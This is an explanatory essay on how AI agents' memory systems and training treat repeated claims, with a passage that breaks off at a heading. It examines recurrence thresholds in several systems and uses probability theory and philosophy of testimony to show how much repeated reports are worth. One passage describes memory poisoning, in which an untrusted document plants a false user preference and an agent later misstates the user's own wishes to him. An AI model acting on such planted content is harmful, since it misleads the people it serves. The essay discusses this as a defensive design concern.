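# When Repetition Stands In for Truth in What AI Systems Consolidate

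## What it means for an AI system to consolidate a claim

AI systems that work with language take in far more text than they keep. Consolidation turns some of that passing input into something that later behaviour relies on, stored either in the model's parameters or in separate notes. A claim that recurs often in the input tends to have a better chance of being kept and later treated as established fact. Sometimes the claim deserves this, but claims also recur because people copy them, because one person keeps insisting on them, or because a system repeats its own output, and a count of repetitions doesn't distinguish between these cases.

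### Learning in the weights

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It makes these predictions with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Developers train the network by running text through it, not by writing facts into it. When a prediction is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more probable next time.

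Pretraining is the long first round of this. It takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. It produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then adapt to particular uses. Continued training here means any adjustment of the weights after pretraining. In one form, which the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) calls continual pre-training, developers train the model on new text to update its facts or teach it a specialist field. They often mix in some of the old text, because a network that trains only on new material tends to lose what it learned earlier.

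No one judges individual claims in this process. If a sentence about a server's backups appears forty times in the training text, it affects the weights forty times, unless the developers have first removed the copies (deduplication). The finished weights contain no record of which documents each claim came from, so they don't show whether forty people wrote the sentence or one.

### Notes outside the model

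Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop on its own. At each step the model works from its weights and its context, which consists of the instructions, messages and documents that the surrounding software gives it. The context is limited in size, and each new session starts with a fresh one. An agent with memory can keep information between sessions by writing notes to a file or database, some of which the software later retrieves into the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged. A person can open the store and correct a single note, which is much harder to do with a fact spread across a network's weights.

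Many AI memory systems keep a short-term store for the current work and a long-term store that persists across sessions. This arrangement, like the word consolidation, comes from psychology. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI, traces it to the Atkinson–Shiffrin model of 1968, in which information enters sensory memory, passes into short-term memory and then consolidates into long-term memory. *RecMem* (2026), which presents one such system for agents, defines consolidation as transforming raw interactions into long-term storage that the agent can retrieve.

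Promotion is the step at which a memory system moves a candidate claim from the temporary store to the lasting one, and the promotion rule is the test that the candidate must pass. OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, a documentation page for an agent program, describes a working case. Every night a background job ranks the recent short-term notes. A note becomes a candidate for the lasting file only if it clears three minimums: an overall score, the number of times the agent has recalled it, and the number of different queries that brought it up. The last two make this a recurrence threshold, a promotion rule that requires a claim or topic to have appeared, or been recalled, at least a set number of times. (The actual numbers vary from system to system.)

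The two forms of consolidation can also be linked. *Panini* (2026), a proposal for learning through stored text, suggests using the store to choose what developers should eventually train into the weights, and gives frequently recurring entities as one example. How often an entity appears in the store could then affect the model's weights.

### What "belief" means here

Suppose a company has several agents that look after its servers and write notes to one shared store. Commercial products already allow this, as Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains. Five notes in the store say that a certain server deletes its backups on Fridays. An agent repeats this to an engineer who asks about the server, and when it plans a repair, it copies the backups elsewhere on Thursday. Here, "belief" only has to mean that the system asserts the claim and acts on it.

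Philosophers, computer scientists and economists disagree about whether language models have beliefs in a fuller sense. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) makes the question testable. If a model behaves as though it holds a belief, a single degree of belief inferred from some of its answers should predict its other answers and its decisions. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds, there is some reason to doubt that it behaves this way. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, uses a narrower sign of belief, which is whether a model's answers stay consistent across related questions.

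An agent can repeat a claim without acting on it. It might say the backup files are deleted whenever someone asks, yet still schedule a restore from them for Saturday. An agent can also store a note that a user said something without treating it as true. *MRMS* (2026), a memory design for long-lived agents, relies mainly on this distinction for stability, recording information quickly but taking longer to commit to it.

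*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that reads an untrusted document asserting that the user prefers public disclosure. During consolidation, a model condenses the document into the user's profile without recording where the claim came from. In a later session, the agent retrieves the profile and tells the user that he had asked for the information to be public.

### Five notes and how they got there

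The five notes about Friday's backups could have come about in several ways.

Five agents may each have checked the backup folder on a different Friday, listing its contents before and after the nightly job, and found the files gone.

Five agents may have copied a single note from a handover file into the shared store, each under its own name.

A third possibility is that a user picked up the idea once and then mentioned it in five conversations, and the agent made a note each time.

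An agent may also have read a single web page about the server's software and summarised it in five sessions, wording it differently each time. No two of these notes share a sentence, so a filter that removes exact duplicates keeps them all. The page may also describe a different version of the software from the one the company runs.

Or the agent produced the repeated notes alone. It retrieved its own note and mentioned the deletion in a reply. The software that searches old conversations for things worth keeping then saved that reply as a new note. After four rounds of this, there are five notes instead of one.

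One can count occurrences, sources, and independent observations in these histories. An occurrence is one appearance of the claim. A source is one distinct party that states it. An independent observation is one separate instance of someone or something checking the fact directly, in this case by looking at the server.

| How the five notes arose | Occurrences | Sources | Independent observations |
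|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate checks | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One note copied by five agents | 5 | 5, going by the names on the notes | at most 1 |
| One user repeating himself | 5 | 1 | at most 1 |
| One web page paraphrased five times | 5 | 1 | at most 1 |
| The agent restating its own note | 5 | 1 | at most 1 |

"At most" is needed because whoever first made the claim may have looked at the server or may have guessed. A system that counts sources instead of occurrences avoids being misled by an insistent user, a paraphrased page or an agent repeating itself, but it still counts five sources for the copied note. Only the last column separates copying from checking, and it is the hardest to fill in because copied notes and independently checked notes can have the same wording.

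Even the five checks may provide less evidence than five independent checks would. If every agent ran the same monitoring script, and that script reports archived files as deleted, the agents agree because of the script. Reports that agree partly because they share a source, a prompt, a tool or a bias are correlated evidence. Probability theory addresses how much this sharing reduces their value as evidence.

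To tell such histories apart, a system needs lineage: the record of what a claim was derived from, back to its first source. He and Yu use the name false corroboration for the error of taking several records from one upstream source as independent agreement, and they give an exact test against it. Trace each record back through everything it depends on until the trail reaches items that depend on nothing further, its roots. Write R(u) for the set of roots of record u that the system's policy recognises. Two records u and v are independent only if

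R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅,

that is, if both have recognised roots and they share none. The copied notes fail because they all lead back to the handover file, and the paraphrases fail because they lead back to the page. The agent's restatements fail as well, provided the system recorded that each reply drew on a retrieved note. OpenClaw deals with that last case more bluntly. Before it searches old transcripts for new material, it removes the passages that it had marked as recalled from memory, so that the agent cannot learn its own notes a second time.

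The insistent user is a harder case because signed user messages are among He and Yu's examples of roots. Read literally, this makes five messages from one man five separate roots, and the notes made from them pass. A system would need a further rule tying messages to their sender. The faulty script gets through in the same way unless the record lists it as something the checks depended on.

Keeping a claim's lineage takes deliberate effort, because tidying up a store works against it. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation of a clean-up feature, acknowledges that agents' stores fill with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. The feature merges the duplicates into a new store. This is sensible, but if a merge keeps the claim and drops the record of where each copy came from, nobody working from the new store can tell which of the five histories lay behind the claim.

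A fully traceable claim can still be false. *TRACE* (2026), a design for keeping the shared memory of several agents valid, gives the example of a booking confirmation, which remains authentic and traceable after someone cancels the booking. Similarly, five careful checks of a backup schedule in March would still be well documented in May, even if an administrator had changed the schedule in April.

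### Likely to be needed, or likely to be true

A good argument for letting frequency decide what to keep predates language models. In 1991, the psychologists Anderson and Schooler proposed in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* that human memory prioritizes what is most likely to be needed. Each memory has a need probability p, the chance that the person will need it now. Considering a memory has a cost C, and successfully retrieving it brings a gain G. A well-adapted memory system considers memories in descending order of p and stops when C > pG, meaning that the cost of considering the next one exceeds its expected gain. It can estimate p from the past, because things that have come up often and recently are more likely to come up again.

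That inequality doesn't take into account whether a claim is true. A false rumour has a high need probability if half the company asks about it every week, and an agent that expects the question benefits from keeping a note on it. The Friday backups will probably come up again under all five histories, so a note on them is also worth keeping within reach. But under four of those histories, the second to fifth notes add hardly any evidence for the deletion beyond what the first one gave.

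A recurrence threshold can be a sound rule for deciding what to keep within reach even when it is a poor guide to what to believe. *NeuSymMS* (2026), another agent memory system, promotes many kinds of fact once the agent has accessed them often enough. Its designers treat the access count as a signal of importance, which is reasonable. This becomes a problem if the promoted note later returns to a prompt as a flat statement, with no sign that it was promoted because it was accessed often. He and Yu point out that retrieval frequency reflects how a store's index is laid out and is not independent corroboration.

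For some claims, the difference between being repeated and being true hardly matters. If a user says five times that he is vegetarian, little better evidence is available, and saying it once would have been enough. Memory in consumer products consists largely of such claims. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes how ChatGPT builds its memory of a user in the background, names three aims: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and staying current. None of them covers whether the user is right about the outside world. The server's schedule does not depend on what anyone says about it, so whether a claim about it has been repeated and whether it is true are entirely separate questions.

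*Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing systems often conflate the different qualities of a memory, and it scores future utility and factual confidence separately. It then combines these with three other scores into one weighted total, so a claim's usefulness can make up for weak support. The confidence score measures how closely a claim's wording matches earlier turns of the conversation. This helps catch details that the model invented, but not false claims that a user keeps repeating, because those match the conversation too.

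Separate gates avoid the trade-off. In *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a framework for agents on mobile devices, information stays provisional until a staged process finds it useful and sufficiently trustworthy, and no content can raise its own trust level. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with users over long periods, requires a candidate for most kinds of memory to pass four gates: somebody stated it directly, it concerns the right subject, it would change later answers or actions, and the agent could not easily find it out again. The backup note would probably fail the last gate, however many copies of it there were, because an agent with access to the server can read the schedule in its configuration.

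Several kinds of evidence help show how repetition affects such systems. Published designs and product documentation show what builders chose to count, but seldom whether they chose well. Probability theory shows how much repeated reports are worth as evidence under stated assumptions. Psychologists have measured how repetition alone makes statements seem truer to people, and computer scientists have run experiments on prompts, both stages of training, and agents' notes. Attacks and audits test what coordinated repetition can do to working systems, and a few trials directly compare promotion rules.

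## How memory systems count repetition: published designs and product documentation

A memory system that promotes what recurs needs a computable definition of recurrence, and builders have chosen quite different ones. *RecMem* counts exchanges on a similar topic. OpenClaw mostly counts how often a search turns up a note. MemoryOS adds the number of retrievals to the amount of conversation, and Titans learns most from what it failed to predict. The papers and documentation give these rules in enough detail to work through by hand. The designers mostly wanted to lower cost and improve recall, not to test truth.

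### Counting exchanges on a topic

*RecMem* treats each exchange as one unit, made up of a user's message, the assistant's reply and a timestamp. An embedding model turns each new exchange into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system saves the text and its vector in a temporary layer, which the designers call subconscious memory. This stage takes very little compute because no language model runs.

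The system then looks for recurrence. It finds the stored exchanges nearest to the new one and keeps those that are similar enough:

R = { s in N : cos(v, v_s) ≥ θ_sim }

Here N is the set of nearest exchanges, v is the new exchange's vector, and v_s is the vector of a stored exchange s. Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If R contains at least θ_count exchanges, a language model reads the whole cluster in date order, writes one or more short narratives (episodes), and then extracts separate facts that the narratives left out. The designers recommend θ_sim = 0.7 and θ_count = 5 for casual conversation, and 0.6 and 4 for longer, task-oriented work. In their worked example the count includes the new exchange, so the fifth exchange on a topic meets a threshold of 5.

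The formula has no term for who made a claim or how they knew it. If the Friday-backup claim came up in five conversations, it would form the same cluster whether five people had checked the server or one person had repeated the claim each time. A conversation in which an engineer only asks whether the server deletes its backups would probably count too, because the question and the claim share a topic and most of their words.

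A denial probably counts too, because the designers describe the comparison as a check of topical similarity, and "the server keeps its Friday backups" is on the same topic as "the server deletes its Friday backups". This is an inference from the rule, since they did not test pairs of contradictory statements. If it is right, three claims and two denials trigger consolidation as readily as five claims.

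What becomes of the disagreement depends on the language model's instructions. The prompt for extracting facts tells the model to keep a fact that contradicts a stored one and to record it as a dated change. The prompt for answering questions tells it to prefer the most recent memory when memories conflict. One mistaken denial on Thursday could therefore override four correct reports from earlier in the week. The number of exchanges earned the topic its place in the store, but it has no say in which version the agent repeats. (Extraction can also turn "I think it deletes them" into "it deletes them", which experiments on agents' notes examine directly.)

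The threshold also stops applying once a topic has an episode. Before counting anything, the system compares each new exchange with the nearest existing episode. If the two are similar enough, it uses a language model to merge them, unless the model judges that they concern different situations. If the store already has an episode about the server's backups, and somebody mentions for the first time that the Friday job also wipes the logs, that remark can enter the lasting store immediately, even though the topic had to recur before it got an episode.

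### What the threshold buys

RecMem waits in order to save money. The rival systems in the paper call a language model on every exchange or small batch of exchanges, and RecMem is based on the view that most of that work is wasted. The paper compares RecMem with three of these systems, Mem0, A-Mem and MemoryOS, and with giving the model the entire conversation. One benchmark, LoCoMo, has ten long conversations between two people and 1,540 questions about them. The other, LongMemEval-S, has 500 much longer conversations in which a user asks an assistant for help. The results below are with GPT-4.1-mini as the language model.

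| System | LoCoMo accuracy | LongMemEval-S accuracy | Tokens to build memory, LoCoMo | Tokens to build memory, LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecMem | 81.1% | 76.8% | 193,000 | 365,000 |
| MemoryOS | 67.6% | 74.4% | 401,000 | 669,000 |
| A-Mem | 68.8% | 71.6% | 1,460,000 | 1,264,000 |
| Mem0 | 62.9% | 71.2% | 1,521,000 | 1,627,000 |
| Entire conversation | 84.2% | 66.2% | none | none |

A token is a word or a piece of one, and the token columns are averages per conversation. The headline reduction of 87% is relative to Mem0 on LoCoMo. Relative to MemoryOS, the rival that used the fewest tokens, the reduction is about half, which is still large for a system that also answered more questions correctly.

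Here, "correctly" means that a language model judged the answer to match a reference answer taken from the conversations. Systems are therefore rewarded for reporting what the speakers said, and one that repeated a speaker's mistake about the world would be marked correct. The evaluation also left out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which contain false premises, on the grounds that they lack reliable reference answers. Earlier studies left them out too, but these are the questions closest to the problem of false claims. The benchmarks are good evidence that a recurrence threshold can save money without harming recall, but not that it keeps falsehoods out.

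The threshold keeps little out of the agent's answers, because every exchange stays in the subconscious layer word for word and the agent searches that layer each time it answers a question. Removing the layer lowered accuracy on LoCoMo from 81.1% to 51.9%. A single remark about the backups can therefore turn up in an answer the next day without being promoted. Promotion determines which material a language model summarises, links together and stores as standalone facts.

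The recommended value of 5 likewise came from a trade-off between token costs and accuracy. Raising the threshold to 6 lowered the LoCoMo score to 78.9%, while token costs fell only gradually. The designers suggest that some recurring topics then went unsummarised, and that the clusters that did qualify were too big to summarise well. These are sensible reasons for choosing 5, but they don't concern how many times a claim must appear before it is credible. The paper describes recurrence as a proxy for salience and acknowledges the obvious drawback that a safety instruction a user gives only once may never get the fuller treatment.

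The designers also cite two theories of human memory, the Atkinson–Shiffrin model and complementary learning systems, for the principle that only repeated patterns consolidate into stable long-term memory. The second theory fits that principle imperfectly, because much of the repetition it describes happens inside the brain after a single event. In the 1995 version by McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, the hippocampus stores an experience quickly and then replays it to the cortex, which learns slowly. The theory explains how a network can learn new material without destroying the old, and the process would work as well on a vivid mistake as on an accurate memory.

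### Counting recalls

OpenClaw's nightly job, which its developers call dreaming, has three phases named after stages of sleep. The light phase gathers recent notes and transcripts, removes duplicate signals and lists candidates. The REM phase looks for recurring themes and writes reflections on them. The deep phase scores the candidates and is the only phase that writes to MEMORY.md, a short file that the agent normally loads at the start of every session.

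The score is a weighted sum of six signals. Suppose each signal runs from 0 to 1 and the note about Friday's backups has come up several times in the past week. The table below uses the documented weights, with invented values in the fourth column.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight | Example value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the note matched the searches that found it | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
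| Frequency | How many short-term signals it has gathered | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.192 |
| Query diversity | How many different queries brought it up | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 |
| Recency | How fresh it is | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Consolidation | How strongly it recurs across days | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Conceptual richness | How many concept tags it carries for its length | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.767 |

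OpenClaw's *Memory*, the reference page for the program's memory commands, lists default minimums of a 0.75 score, three recalls and three distinct queries. The backup note meets the score minimum but also needs the three recalls and three distinct queries. With a frequency value of 0.7 instead of 0.8, it would have scored 0.743 and failed. Frequency, query diversity and consolidation each raise the score for some form of repetition, and together they carry 0.49 of the weight.

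A note with no frequency signal could still reach 0.76 if every other signal were perfect, which just clears the minimum. The score used to depend more on frequency. OpenClaw's *Dreaming (experimental)*, an older version of the documentation, describes four signals, with frequency weighted at 0.35. Under those weights, a note with no frequency signal could reach only 0.65, too low for any mode of the program to promote it. Now the separate minimum of three recalls keeps a note nobody has looked up from being promoted.

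A recall means only that a search returned the note, not that anyone confirmed it or even that the agent used it. The older documentation says that every hit in a memory search counts, and the current version also includes signals from the processing of daily notes. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* says that a memory is promoted because it "kept being useful", not because somebody wrote it confidently. The count is therefore an estimate of need, in Anderson and Schooler's sense, and it can mislead as a test of truth because doubting a note can raise its count. An engineer who doubts the note about the backups might ask the agent about it in three different ways over a week. If each question leads to a search that finds the note, her questions produce the three recalls and three distinct queries that it needs for promotion. She can still prevent the promotion by deleting the line from the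 daily file, because the deep phase rereads that file before promoting anything. But she has to know to do that, and none of the six signals records that someone checked a note and found it wrong.

The count can also include the system's own visits to a note. Each visit by the light or REM phase adds a small boost to the note's score, which fades with time. In a beta of version 2026.4.12, OpenClaw's developers raised this boost so that repeated visits by the dreaming job alone could get a note promoted after several days. Until then, such notes had stalled just below the minimum score. The final release notes list the same change, along with a fix that stops the job from taking in its own diary-writing sessions as new material, so the release strengthened one feedback loop while removing another. The current documentation still describes the boost for repeated visits, but query diversity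 now counts only distinct *interactive* queries. If the minimum of three queries uses the same count, the job can no longer promote a note by itself, though it can still raise a borderline note above the minimum score.

### Refusing by origin

OpenClaw checks where each memory came from rather than relying on the count to keep bad material out. Its developers argue that scanning a memory's content cannot reliably catch planted falsehoods. The program gives every entry one of four origins: typed by the owner, derived by the agent from the owner's material, untrusted (such as web pages or other people in a group chat), or system instructions. Code assigns the label and keeps it in a database field that the model cannot change by writing text, so a web page that claims to be a message from the owner is still labeled untrusted. The release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1* list this check together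 with the decision to switch dreaming on by default.

The program removes untrusted and system entries before ranking, rather than giving them a low score that enough recalls could outweigh. In the developers' words, "no amount of recall frequency promotes untrusted content" into the lasting files. Scheduled jobs and sub-agents can't produce candidates either. Because the program strips out recalled text before it searches transcripts, a fact that the agent has recalled a hundred times "stays one fact" in the store, though those recalls still count toward the frequency signal.

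These rules sort the five histories of the backup note better than any count could, but not perfectly. An agent can't get its own note promoted by restating it. The web page that it paraphrased in five sessions isn't promoted either, provided that the agent fetched the page with a tool that declares its results as coming from the network. After such a result, the program treats everything the agent writes in the rest of that turn as untrusted. Reading a local file doesn't trigger this, so if someone had saved the same page to disk, the agent's summary would count as its own work and could be promoted. A handover note copied from a local file can be promoted in the same way.

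The insistent user also gets his claim promoted if he is the owner. His messages have the most trusted origin, and the program can't tell that he got the idea from a colleague who guessed. But if an agent looks up the backup schedule on the software maker's website, which might be the most reliable source anyone has, the program will never promote the resulting note. An origin label records who was in a position to plant a claim. That is a sound basis for a security rule, but the rule also blocks some good evidence.

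### Other things to count

MemoryOS, the cheapest of RecMem's rivals, takes its name from computer operating systems, which keep busy data close at hand. In *Memory OS of AI Agent* (2025), Kang and colleagues group stretches of conversation into segments by topic and give each segment a heat:

heat = α·N_visit + β·L_interaction + γ·R_recency

N_visit is the number of times the agent has retrieved the segment, L_interaction is the number of exchanges in it, and R_recency starts at 1 and decays as the segment goes unused. When a segment's heat passes a threshold, the system uses the segment to update a long-term profile of the user, then resets L_interaction to zero so that the same exchanges don't also trigger the next update. When space runs out, the system removes the segments with the lowest heat first.

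With all three weights at 1 and a threshold of 5, a segment of five exchanges from this morning is hot enough even with no retrievals. One user can produce such a segment by talking about the backups for ten minutes. OpenClaw, by contrast, would require three different queries. But a user profile mostly records what someone cares about, and ten minutes of talk is decent evidence of that.

The saved memories that OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in April 2024 needed no repetition. The model wrote a note after a single strong cue, such as an instruction to remember that the user was going to Singapore in July. However, it did not retain information that nobody had flagged, and notes went out of date when no later mention refreshed them. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that drew on many past conversations to address both problems.

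Titans goes further and makes repetition count for less each time. In *Titans* (2025), Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni of Google Research describe a language model with a small extra network inside it that serves as its memory. The weights of that network keep changing while the model reads. For each piece of text, the model computes a key k and a value v, roughly a cue and what ought to come back in response to it. The memory M tries to produce the value from the key, and its error is

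ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this error, which the designers call surprise, gives the direction and size of the correction to the weights. Unexpected text produces a large error and changes the memory a lot. A second term carries some of the recent surprise forward, so the memory also takes in what follows a striking event, and a third term makes old content fade.

Without the carry-over and the fading, if each reading of a repeated claim closes half of the remaining gap between the memory's output and the value, the first reading closes 50% of the original gap, the second another 25 points, and the third 12.5. After five readings, about 97% of the gap is closed. Five copies still leave a stronger trace than one, but the fifth adds only about 3 points. In RecMem, by contrast, the fifth copy triggers consolidation at the default threshold.

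Behrouz and colleagues also appeal to human memory, as RecMem does, noting that people remember events that violate their expectations. Human memory evidently responds to both surprise and repetition, so a designer can find support in psychology for either rule. But surprise isn't a sign of truth either. If a model has read many accurate accounts of how a backup program works, a false claim about the program will register as more surprising than another accurate account, and will change the weights more.

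## What probability theory says repetition is worth

A fifth copy of a claim counts heavily in RecMem and hardly at all in Titans. How much it should count depends on how the copies came about, and probability theory can quantify the difference this makes.

### Five reports and five copies

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the server deletes its backups on Fridays. In odds, that is 1 to 9. An agent then checks the folder and reports that the files are gone. Agents like this one are right 80% of the time, whether or not the server deletes anything, so the report is four times as likely if the claim is true (80%) as if it is false (20%). This ratio is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for using it:

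new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

After one report, the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. The engineer can multiply the odds by 4 again for each further report if the reports are independent given the facts. This means that, whatever the server actually does, one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

| Independent reports | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
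| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 256 to 9 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 9 | 0.99 |

Counting reports works very well here. Five reports from mediocre agents make an unlikely claim nearly certain, and the engineer doesn't need to know which agents to trust.

Suppose four of the five agents copied the first one's note. Once the first note exists, the other four will appear whether or not the claim is true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.31. The store looks the same in both cases, but the right degree of belief is 0.99 in one and 0.31 in the other.

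Denials matter as much as assertions. If agents are right 80% of the time whether they assert or deny a claim, each independent denial divides the odds by 4. Three reports of deletion and two denials therefore give the engineer the same probability as a single report, 0.31. A count of exchanges on the topic, like RecMem's, doesn't distinguish denials from assertions.

### Between copies and independent reports

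Most real reports fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians have a convenient formula for the effective number of sources, the number of fully independent reports that would carry as much evidence as the correlated ones at hand:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reports and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 for independent reports to 1 for copies. With five reports and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of reports is 5/3, or about 1.7. Raising the likelihood ratio of 4 to the power 5/3 gives about 10, which raises the engineer's probability from 0.10 to about 0.53.

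More reports of the same kind would help only a little. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 2 here. A thousand such reports would be worth less than two independent ones, and the engineer's probability would never pass 0.64.

The formula is exact for the precision of an average when every measurement is equally precise and every pair equally correlated. For yes-or-no reports it is only an approximation, because the same pairwise correlation can arise in different ways. Suppose that half the time all five agents read one shared log, and otherwise each checks separately. Any two reports then have a correlation of 0.5, and five that agree bring the engineer's probability to 0.38. Suppose instead that each agent decides for itself whether to read the shared log, and does so about 71% of the time. The correlation is still 0.5, but five reports that agree now bring her probability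 to 0.56, because it is less likely that all five relied on the log. The formula gives 0.53, which lies between the two. It is a useful correction to a raw count, but it requires an estimate of r, and there is little to base that estimate on if the system keeps no lineage.

### What correlation does to a crowd

The classic mathematical argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. In 1785 he considered a group, such as a jury, that votes on a question with two possible answers. He assumed that members vote independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

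Copying can wipe out this gain. In one standard model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when judging alone, and half the voters in a very large group copy, then about 80% of the votes are right when the leader is right, but only about 30% when the leader is wrong. The majority therefore matches the leader either way and is right 60% of the time, no more often than the leader alone. If only a tenth of the voters copy, about 54% still vote correctly when the leader is wrong, so the majority is right. In this example, the majority can outvote a wrong leader only if fewer than one voter in six copies.

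Voters can also make the same mistake without copying each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes can be statistically dependent even when no vote influenced another. Shared evidence, a shared method or even a hot room can push many people toward the same answer. The faulty monitoring script is a shared cause of this kind.

Holding the shared causes fixed, such as what the script did, makes the votes independent, but Condorcet's other assumption then fails. Voters may be right more often than not across all questions, but they won't be on the questions where the script misreports. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem that allows for this. It assumes only that favourable circumstances are at least as common as equally unfavourable ones. For example, voters must be 70% reliable at least as often as they are 30% reliable, and the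 same must hold for every other pair of reliabilities that add up to 100%. Larger groups are then still better than smaller ones, but even very large groups remain fallible. As a group grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither side. If the script misreports on a tenth of the company's servers and agents are otherwise reliable, adding more agents that run it can't raise the group's accuracy above 90%.

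Without that assumption, a crowd can do worse than one of its members. Suppose voters are 95% reliable on half the questions and 45% reliable on the other half. A single voter is right 70% of the time. The majority vote of a very large crowd is right on almost all of the first half and wrong on almost all of the second, so it is right about 50% of the time. Adding votes makes the majority more likely to choose whichever answer each voter is more likely to choose, and on the second half that answer is wrong.

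### When a follower's agreement adds something

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking when a second witness is worth hearing at all. Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) has a well-known image for a useless check. A man isn't sure that he remembers when his train leaves, so he calls to mind a page of the timetable. This confirms the first memory only if the second is itself accurate. Otherwise, Wittgenstein writes, it is as if someone bought "several copies of the morning paper" to assure himself that what it said was true. The passage is about private memory, but it fits an agent that looks up its own restated notes. (A second copy of the paper does have one use, which is to reveal a misprint in the first. In the same way, duplicate notes can show that one of them was damaged in storage.)

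Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, put the point into Bayesian terms. He considers a novice who has to choose between rival experts, and who notices that one of them has more supporters. If X and Y are the events that two people each accept a claim H, the likelihood ratio for their agreement splits into two factors:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

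The first factor is what X's opinion is worth alone, which is 4 in the backup example. The second is what Y's agreement adds. If Y blindly follows a guru, he is certain to agree whether or not the guru is right, so the second factor is 1/1, or 1. It is also 1 if Y follows the guru 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. An agent that copies some notes and skips others at random is one too, although its notes won't match the original store exactly.

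Y's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach his opinion by a separate route, such as his own experiment. Or he may start from X's reasons, look for objections X missed, and accept the claim only after finding they fail.

The second way has caused the most argument. Jennifer Lackey, whose 2013 paper Barnett discusses in *Belief Dependence*, denies that a wholly dependent opinion must be worthless. A sensible follower considers whether the source is reliable and watches for reasons to doubt the claim, so his continued agreement gives an outsider some evidence. David Coady similarly defends rumours by arguing that people don't repeat everything they hear, so a story that has passed through many tellers has survived some scrutiny.

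To see how much such scrutiny is worth in the backup example, suppose that a second agent copies the first agent's note only after a check that would expose half of all errors and never rejects a true claim. The second agent always agrees with a correct note and agrees with a wrong one half the time, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the engineer's probability from 0.31 to 0.47. A second independent report would have raised it to 0.64, and a blind copy would have left it at 0.31. Four followers who each catch errors independently would raise it to 0.88. If all four run the same check and so miss the same errors, her probability rises only to 0.47, as with one follower.

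Barnett accepts Lackey's examples but keeps the principle that a completely dependent opinion adds nothing, by defining dependence through prediction. One opinion is completely dependent on another if someone who knew the first could have been certain of the second in advance. A follower who might have caught a mistake isn't predictable in this way, so his agreement counts. This seems the better description, partly because it covers agreement without copying. Barnett imagines millions of people who sex chickens by watching how they strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They may have discovered it separately and never met, but they will all give the same verdict on a given chicken, so their shared verdict deserves 90% confidence, the same as the verdict of one of them. Several agents that run the same language model with the same instructions on the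 same document can be almost as dependent on one another.

His harder cases matter for stores that summarise. Dawn asks three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may be more reliable than any of them, and no single friend's answer predicts hers, but her answer adds no evidence for someone who already has all three. Similarly, a system that treats a summary of three notes as a fourth source counts some of the evidence twice. Chad copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. His answers differ from hers one time in six, but only because of the die, so he adds no evidence either. Random errors likewise don't make a paraphrase any more independent of its source.

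Recording a check also differs in practice from recording an agreement. Suppose an agent copies a colleague's note because it has found the colleague's past notes accurate. The engineer's confidence should rise because of that finding, not because the note was copied. The copy adds nothing if the store already contains the finding, and if the store contains only the copy, she has to guess that somebody vetted the source.

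John Pollock, in a comment that Goldman records, proposed treating opinions as independent by default. Without evidence to the contrary, we would assume that one person's holding an opinion doesn't affect how likely another is to hold it, given the truth. A system that counts notes at face value in effect adopts this default. The default is reasonable for strangers who report from different places, but where agents routinely read each other's notes, there is plenty of evidence against independence.

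A company can also arrange for more independence. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth when their opinions haven't directly influenced one another. His example is a doctor who sets the first doctor's diagnosis aside when giving a second opinion. An agent could likewise inspect the backup folder before it sees the existing note, though an agent that has read the note may know better where to look.

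### Familiarity as a clue

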